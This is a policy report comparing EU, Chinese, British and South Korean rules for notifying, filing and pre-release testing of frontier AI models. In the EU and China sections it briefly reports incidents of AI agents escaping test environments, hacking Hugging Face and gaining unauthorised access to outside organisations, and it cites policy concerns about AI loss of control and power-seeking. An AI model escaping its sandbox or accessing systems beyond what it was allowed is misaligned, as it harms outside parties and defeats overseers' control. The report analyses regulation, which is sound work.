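A developer that thinks its model is less capable than its compute suggests can argue this in the notice. It must show that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly recommend adding technical details such as the model's architecture and the amount of training data.

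Safeguards do not strengthen the argument. A model that could assist with a chemical attack stays in the category even if its developer has trained it to refuse, because the risk remains and the developer has to keep managing it.

The developer bears the burden of proof. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the developer must meet every duty for models with systemic risk in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the developer. A substantial change in the facts would require a new notice.

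The standard for high-impact capabilities also changes, because the definition refers to the most advanced models of the day. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would probably have a stronger case for exemption in 2027 than in 2025. But Article 52 lets developers request reassessment, after six months, only if the Commission designated their model under its own criteria. It provides no such procedure for a model that entered the category through its compute and has since fallen behind.

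### Research, older models, open weights and modifications

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that trains a very large model purely as an experiment probably has no duty to notify. The guidelines, however, treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would cover a developer that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to suspend, but probably not one that used it only to help its own researchers.

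**Older models.** Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines treat further development by the same company as part of the same model, so a company could apparently keep improving an old model and still keep the later deadline. Companies that were training or planning a new model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, and intended to market it later, were expected to notify by 16 August 2025.

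**Open weights.** Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, and Article 52 makes no exception for open weights, so an open-weight developer has to send the same notice as one that keeps its weights private.

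A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25. A company that crosses it has to notify the Commission of the modified model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large, so most fine-tuned versions of a powerful open-weight model don't require a new notice.

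### What the Code of Practice adds

The notice says almost nothing about what a model can do. The AI Office gets most of that information later, under Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way to meet these duties in a chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign it accept the following deadlines, which supplement the notice under Article 52:

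| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm its safety and security framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
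| Finish a new risk assessment and report for a deliberate change that undermines the old one | Before making the change available |
| Send the AI Office an updated report | Within five business days of confirming the update |
| Update the reports on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risk in general. If a company confirmed its framework at the last permitted moment, the AI Office would receive it about a week before the launch. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level of its existing models. This estimate could warn the AI Office of a more dangerous model well before the company begins to train it.

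The model report explains why the company considers the risks of a particular model acceptable, describes the safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company must complete a full risk assessment before the launch, but it can hand over the report on launch day, which leaves the AI Office no time to read it first.

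A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must still promptly provide an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. For a launch on Thursday 1 October 2026, the full report could have arrived as late as 22 October.

These reports go to a regulator, whereas the state laws rely mainly on publication. Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office receives the full documents, except for material that a company must withhold under national security law. An American developer might therefore have to remove the NSA's classified findings from its report.

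The Code also covers more incidents than California's law. A company must make its first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights falls under the five-day rule even if nobody has been hurt.

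### Companies that signed and companies that did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which contains all the deadlines above, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still follow the Act. Meta still has to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the duties in Article 55, but the Code's deadlines for the framework and model report do not apply to it. The guidelines require non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The AI Office may also ask them more often for information and access to their models,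 because it will know less about their practices.

In return, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. But signing does not prove compliance, so the Commission can still act against a signatory that breaks the Act.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's risk-management standard "goes far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if companies adopted it widely. Most leading American developers adopted it. CSET assessed the written commitments, so its judgment doesn't cover how well companies have kept them.

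### Powers since August 2026

The guidelines list four powers that took effect on 2 August 2026:

- requesting information from a developer, under Article 91;
- evaluating a model, under Article 92;
- requesting measures such as additional safeguards or the recall of a model from the market, under Article 93;
- imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

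A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the $1 million and $3 million penalties in the state laws. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company must provide and the deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It must also warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

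Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines are consistent with this, since they mention requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which under the guidelines begins with the main training run. But this does not oblige a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

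None of these powers amounts to prior approval. The notice does not start a waiting period, and the Commission's silence has no legal effect on a launch. The company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The requirement to confirm a framework two weeks before launch comes from a voluntary code and gives the AI Office no special power to object during those weeks. If the Commission wants a model off the market, it has to take action against that model under the Act.

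Recalling an open-weight model would also do little once people had downloaded it. The Commission would have to act between the early notice and the launch, and that notice may have included only the amount of compute the developer planned to use.

A recall could still hurt a company more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks the greater danger for companies is an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies. That threat gives developers a reason to consult the AI Office early. The guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training to "ensure timely market placement". If developers began to treat these conversations as clearance, Europe could end up with its own de facto licensing.

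### The first information requests

The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office to prepare for enforcement, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser.

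The first requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler was better placed to know when the first ones arrived because his firm represents developers before the AI Office. The office may have sent others later that week.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other, which also asked about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Mätzler, companies with systemic-risk models had to answer more questions, about Article 55.

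In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The first set of requests that Mondaq describes covered the same subjects, so these were probably the same requests.

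Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays Reuters. That contact was voluntary, and the new powers allowed the Commission to press for the details it still lacked.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is the Act's exclusion for research and development, because the incidents happened during testing. The Commission could reply that its guidelines count development before launch as part of a marketed model's life. That reply works for a model the company has released or is preparing to release, but is much weaker for one it never meant to put on the market.

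Outsiders have little information about the notices. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first list. The Commission's page for the article links to the guidelines but not to a list, so it is unclear whether one has been published. A published list might also omit models still in training, since a developer could argue that the existence of an unannounced model is a trade secret.

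### Whether the threshold is too low

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of this size costs about $7 million. If so, a medium-sized company can cross the threshold with a model well behind the leading ones. The threshold therefore seems low for a category meant to contain the most advanced models.

The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but values it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission can also raise the threshold or exempt a model whose developer makes a good case. A low threshold also stays useful for longer as training methods improve. If a dangerous capability comes to require fewer than 10^26 operations, the EU will still receive notice of models that have it, while the state laws will not cover them.

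These are good reasons to set a low threshold for notification, which requires little more from a developer than a calculation and a letter. They are less convincing for the Article 55 duties, which begin at the same threshold and continue while the Commission considers an objection. Heim and Koessler argued that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. The EU could follow that advice by keeping notification at 10^25 and starting the heavier duties at a higher threshold, but it would then depend more on designation to cover dangerous models between the two.

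### Staffing and self-assessment

The 38 new staff have to help supervise companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Compute notices make this easier because they identify those companies early. The scientific panel adds expertise, and information requests shift much of the evidence-gathering to the companies. But AI Office staff still have to read the answers, and a small team may not finish before a model launches. Companies can launch without waiting for the office to finish, so a staff shortage will weaken oversight rather than delay products.

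The Commission also needs the political will to use its powers. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price," according to Soares. Touzet's group and others urged the Commission to act early because they expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

The reliance on self-assessment is harder to defend. A developer estimates its own compute, writes its own framework and decides whether its model is safe enough to sell. Under commercial pressure, it could make each of these judgements in its own favour. The EU's defence is that the AI Office can check them. The office receives the company's full reasoning, can demand more evidence and can test the model. Staff can report concerns anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on another developer's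 model can file complaints about that developer, according to Help Net Security.

The AI Office used the first of these checks when it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the companies' own accounts inadequate. But it made these requests after the incidents, and to companies that had already volunteered information. Checking an unannounced model before its release would be harder, because the AI Office would have to recognise from a short notice about compute that it should ask for more.

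## China: security assessment and filing before a public service opens

In China, the duty arises when a company opens a service to the public, whatever the model's size. If a chatbot or image generator could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This filing, called *bei'an*, comes later in a model's life than the EU's notice about compute, but officials examine much more than a compute estimate. They mainly check whether the service will produce content that the government prohibits, and in practice companies wait for them to finish before launching.

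### Which services have to file

The filing procedure comes from provisions issued in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that order a news feed. In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply the procedure to some services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

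Article 17 of the Measures, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), limits the duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase. A general chatbot will answer questions about news and politics, so its provider should expect to file. The provider of a public tool that only draws circuit diagrams would have a better case that the duty does not apply, but would be relying on its own reading of a vague term.

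Article 17 does not expressly require a company to file before launch, but enforcement makes launching before filing risky. Under Article 21, officials can order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. By that June, platforms directed by the Shanghai regulator had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline. A second campaign dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products in its first phase, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Neither figure shows how many were unfiled.

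### Filing and registration

A company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national office completes the filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) describes a lighter procedure for applications that directly use an already filed model, for instance through a programming interface (API). Their providers only have to register with the local office. Applications already open to the public must prominently display the model's name and a filing or launch number.

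If a travel company builds a holiday planner on a filed Alibaba model, it can register the planner locally. If it trains its own model, it has to go through the national filing. The notice does not cover fine-tuning the Alibaba model, but the word "directly" suggests that heavy changes could rule out the lighter local registration.

Filing is tied more closely to the product than to the model. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Article 17 requires providers to amend their filings, but the CAC recorded only one change in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were on its list. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably don't lead to a recorded amendment.

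### What the testing standard measures

The CAC's assessments draw on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on an earlier technical document, TC260-003, published in translation as SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard.

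The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the translated standard is titled, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
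- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services, such as medical information.

The tests begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the provider must examine a random sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks another sample after collection. It then prepares a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and banks of test questions, updated monthly. The main minimums are:

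| What the provider tests | Minimum sample or question bank | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| The model's output | 2,000 questions | 90 per cent of sampled output free of all 31 risks |
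| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | At least 95 per cent refused, according to press reports |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | No more than 5 per cent refused, according to press reports |

The two refusal figures in news coverage most likely refer to the two separate question banks, which would explain why they can look contradictory. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which relays a 2024 Financial Times investigation, reports that models may reject no more than 5 per cent of questions. The news agency 24.KG, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that chatbots must refuse at least 95 per cent of dangerous questions.

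The bank of questions that a model should answer exists to stop companies from passing the assessment by blocking every mention of politics. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Companies therefore have to train their models to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than training them to refuse.

A provider could find 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000 and still pass the manual check. If it sampled 1,000 answers, 100 could contain one of the risks and it would still pass. The same output pass mark applies to mild bias, unhelpful medical answers and instructions for a weapon. That tolerance may be reasonable for the first two, but it would be a poor safeguard against the third, where one correct answer could be enough.

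A provider must have a procedure for repeating its own assessment after an important model update. CSET, which published the translation in May 2026, thought it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China. The standard is also recommended rather than mandatory, as the designation "GB/T" indicates. But its introduction describes it as support for filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it.

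Officials supplement the company's results with their own checks. According to The Decoder, they ask the model a series of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and examine its training data and safety procedures.

### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The number of completed filings has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives the totals for 2025, and *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) gives the figures for February 2026.

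| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These totals count registered services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. A developer can file several services, and many apps can use the same model. The list also omits filings that officials rejected or companies abandoned, so its length does not show how hard it is to get listed.

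There is much less evidence about how long filing takes. In 2024, when the procedure was new, one employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the tests took months and involved trial and error. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, compared with 48 in January and February, but its notices give no application dates. It may be working faster or handling more applications at once.

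Even a few months would matter to a developer, as the objections to a 90-day review in the American draft order showed.

### Research, business customers, foreign users and open weights

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding research and internal applications. A laboratory could therefore train China's most capable model and use it for a year to write software or design its successor without filing anything. The EU's rules, by contrast, may require a developer that intends to market a large model to give notice before training starts.

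The duty to file is less clear for services sold only to other businesses. Article 22 counts companies that work through APIs as providers, so a seller is not exempt just because it has no app of its own. But the Measures apply only if the service reaches the public. If a hospital buys access for its doctors, the Measures probably do not require either party to file. If a shop uses the same model in a public chatbot, the shop needs to register or file, and it can use the lighter registration only if the model has already been filed. A developer with business customers therefore has a commercial reason to file even where the legal duty is doubtful.

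If a service based abroad reaches users in mainland China and breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a Chinese company's service that is offered only to people abroad.

The Measures contain no rule for publishing a model's weights. A developer that puts weights online has not necessarily offered the public a service that generates content. On this reading, it could publish the weights first and file later, when it opens a chatbot based on them. Anyone else who used the weights in a public service in China would have their own duty to file.

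This gap is serious because China's leading developers have favoured open weights. The filing system is strictest about public services, which are easier to withdraw than published weights.

### The 2026 rules on human-like services

Separate rules for AI services that imitate human personalities or offer emotional companionship took effect on 15 July 2026. Chinaz's *AI日报* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba took the custom agent features of Doubao and Qwen offline that day. It also describes security assessment and algorithm filing as standard requirements for the industry. By the end of October, the CAC had completed a filing for at least one human-like service.

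The draft rules of December 2025 were more specific about timing than the Interim Measures. According to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026), a provider would have to assess the service and report to the provincial regulator when launching it, when making major technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider would also have to carry out an assessment if the service might endanger national security, the public interest or individual rights.

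User numbers are a sensible trigger for a security assessment of an AI companion that encourages dependence, because it does more damage with a million users than with a thousand. User numbers would be a poor trigger for a model capable of hacking, since a single person could use it to cause great harm.

The draft also required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. These requirements are meant to protect users, so the rules cover more than political censorship, but they do not address the harm a frontier model could cause to people who don't use it.

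### How far severe risks have entered the rules

The testing standard has no separate category for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, but some dangerous answers would still fail. For example, instructions for making a pathogen could count as a threat to national security or as content prohibited by another law. The test measures what the finished service outputs, not what the model could do without its safeguards, which CAISI tries to find out by testing models with fewer of them.

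The standard does require providers to look for backdoors and to guard against attacks on the model, such as malicious inputs and data theft. These measures protect the service itself and do not address the harm a model could do to others by hacking.

Since 2025, Chinese policy has paid more attention to severe risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, adopted on 28 October 2025, added an article on AI. According to Mondaq's summary, the new article supports AI development while stressing ethics, risk monitoring and assessment. It sets a direction for the state but does not require developers to pass a capability test before releasing a model.

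Measures that the CAC issued in September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator, compared with 72 hours for a critical safety incident in New York. A separate emergency guide for generative AI services recommends immediately reporting certain serious incidents, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. Mondaq's examples are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks, so the guide retains much of the system's concern with content.

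Chinese official policy now addresses loss of control more explicitly. China's AI safety framework covers the risk that advanced AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, states that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

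On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. The concern applies to Chinese models too. Researchers reported in August that Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six risks of AI in an article in September. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he put political security first and cyberattacks second, citing Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Biological weapons were not among the six. This order fits the other evidence that cyber risk has become a major concern alongside the older concern with political stability.

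The filing standard that a company must meet before opening a service tests mainly for content. However, Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

### A review based on capability: the export proposal

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control catalogue. This proposal is the closest China has come to a rule for frontier models. Officials had discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, during the summer, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*.

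The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require licences for AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. It would also restrict the core technology of some leading models, including weights and source code. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), this restriction would cover models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

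A developer knows the number of parameters before training starts, so it could tell officials early, but it can't know whether a model will reach the top ten until people have tested or used it. A model could also enter or leave the restricted group without changing, because of what competitors released. The ranking may help officials decide which existing models to control, but it would work badly as a trigger for notice before a launch.

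Under a part of the announcement that took effect immediately, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance until the new catalogue is final. This includes transfers already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the triggers as selling or licensing a technology abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and anything else the ministry later specifies. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a register. ChinaTalk interprets the register as a sign that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

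The ministry's treatment of different releases, reported in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下*, is almost the reverse of the American order against Anthropic:

| How a restricted model would reach foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or online software service | Not an export of the model's technology |
| On servers abroad, such as a foreign customer's | An export that needs a licence |
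| On the developer's own cloud abroad | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| As an open-source release | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company reports it |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter covered foreigners' use of a model on Anthropic's servers, whereas the Chinese ministry looks at whether restricted technology itself moves abroad. The ministry's approach still allows foreign users to ask a restricted model dangerous questions.

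If the ministry adopts this approach, a developer would have to report the open release of a restricted model and could then proceed almost immediately. This would amount to pre-notification of a frontier model and would partly fill the gap that the Interim Measures leave for open weights. But an automatic licence gives officials little time to examine anything. The ministry also intends to exempt technology already in the public domain, so earlier open models would remain uncontrolled.

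Developers have begun to restrict their models' abilities and release without a published order to do so. The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The government's signals are a likely reason, but the companies also had evidence of misuse. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

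### Whether filing is a licence

Journalists often describe China's rules as licensing, as The Straits Times did in its report on the export proposal. The legal text gives some support to those who disagree, because Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing, while Article 23 deals separately with administrative permits and requires one only where another law does. Digital Policy Alert's classification reflects the ambiguity, placing the CAC's notices under "authorisation, registration and licensing" but calling the instrument a "business registration requirement".

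The stronger argument for calling the filing a licence is that the Interim Measures set no deadline after which a company may launch if officials have not objected. A company that opens a covered service without a filing number risks suspension, so official delay holds up the launch, as it would under an approval rule. The official tests reported by the Financial Times also go well beyond recording a document. For a new public chatbot with its own model, filing is therefore a licence in practice, even though the Measures do not use the word.

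China's system has published pass marks, unlike the American review of covered frontier models. A Chinese start-up can build the question banks and test itself before applying. It still can't be sure of passing, because officials ask their own questions and categories such as "harming the national image" leave them wide discretion. Political considerations can also work in a company's favour. According to 24.KG, The Wall Street Journal found that Beijing was trying not to press the industry so hard that it fell behind the United States.

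The description fits the lighter procedure less well, because a company that registers an application on a filed model deals only with its local office and relies on a model that the national regulator has already accepted. The CAC does not explain in its notices how closely local offices examine these registrations or how often they refuse one. Registration is now the more common way for a generative AI product to enter the Chinese market, with 224 registrations in two months compared with 133 national filings.

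## Britain and South Korea: voluntary testing and a statutory threshold

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many leading models before release, although no law gives it access to them. A South Korean law places safety duties on developers above a compute threshold, but it does not clearly require them to report before a release.

### How Britain gets access without a law

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. There, governments and leading developers agreed that states should have a role in testing models before and after release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would not accept and to publish safety frameworks. These commitments were political and gave AISI no right to examine any model.

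The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements with individual developers. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July 2026 that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

Information about other companies is harder to find. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given AISI early access to their latest models. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. In March Narayan gave the same answer about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities. A company could therefore refuse AISI access without the public knowing.

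AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's greater resources give developers a practical reason to cooperate, since AISI may find problems that their own staff missed.

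AISI also publishes some of its findings. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated cyberattack, according to MLex (2026). The model also succeeded in almost three quarters of attempts at other tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI later described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. It also releases testing software and reports on general trends. AISI's results are more valuable to outsiders because CAISI has reportedly been told to stop publishing its assessments. But AISI decides what to publish, so a model without a published report may still have been tested.

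### Which 2026 models AISI tested

Officials have confirmed AISI's access to several models despite the policy of not giving a running commentary. A minister mentioned Mythos and Fable in a Lords debate in June, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, discussed two later models in a letter to a Commons committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Narayan also mentioned Google's Gemini 4 Argon in a speech on 12 October, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

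| Model | Launch or announcement in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | June | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | By October | AISI was testing it before its wider release |

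The official total adds little to this list. An earlier written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), put the number of models tested since 2023 at more than 30. The government gave the same figure six months later, so the figure is a minimum rather than an up-to-date count. It also combines tests before and after deployment.

### When a developer declines

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had offered it only to some American organisations. De Zoete wrote that the company had made clear nobody outside the United States had access.

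That does not fully explain the decision, because AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected American organisations (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

The British government could not penalise the company or order it to hand over the model. The Cabinet Office responded by pointing to AISI's recent test of Astra and its continuing work with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". The article also gives the counter-argument that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy. Three weeks later, there was evidence of a policy from the White House.

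### Whether Washington limits what developers can share

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

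This policy would not necessarily exclude AISI, which could have tested Astra after the Americans but before the public launch. Testing second does leave less time, though. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and the public on 15 October. If the American tests take the full 30 days, AISI has about two weeks before the public launch. If the developer skips the partner stage and releases the model publicly on 1 October, AISI has almost no time.

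It is still unclear whether the unpublished US framework itself restricts sharing with Britain, as Conner asked. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 contains no such ban. The publicly known restrictions came from other sources. As worded, Commerce's June export order would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting AISI's British staff use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The September restriction was only a request, but Anthropic appears to have complied.

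Britain then negotiated with Washington and the companies, and in his October speech Narayan said that the government had worked with them to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, describes this as a reversal of the American policy. But Narayan's words could also describe an arrangement in which the Americans still test first, provided AISI can test before the launch. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

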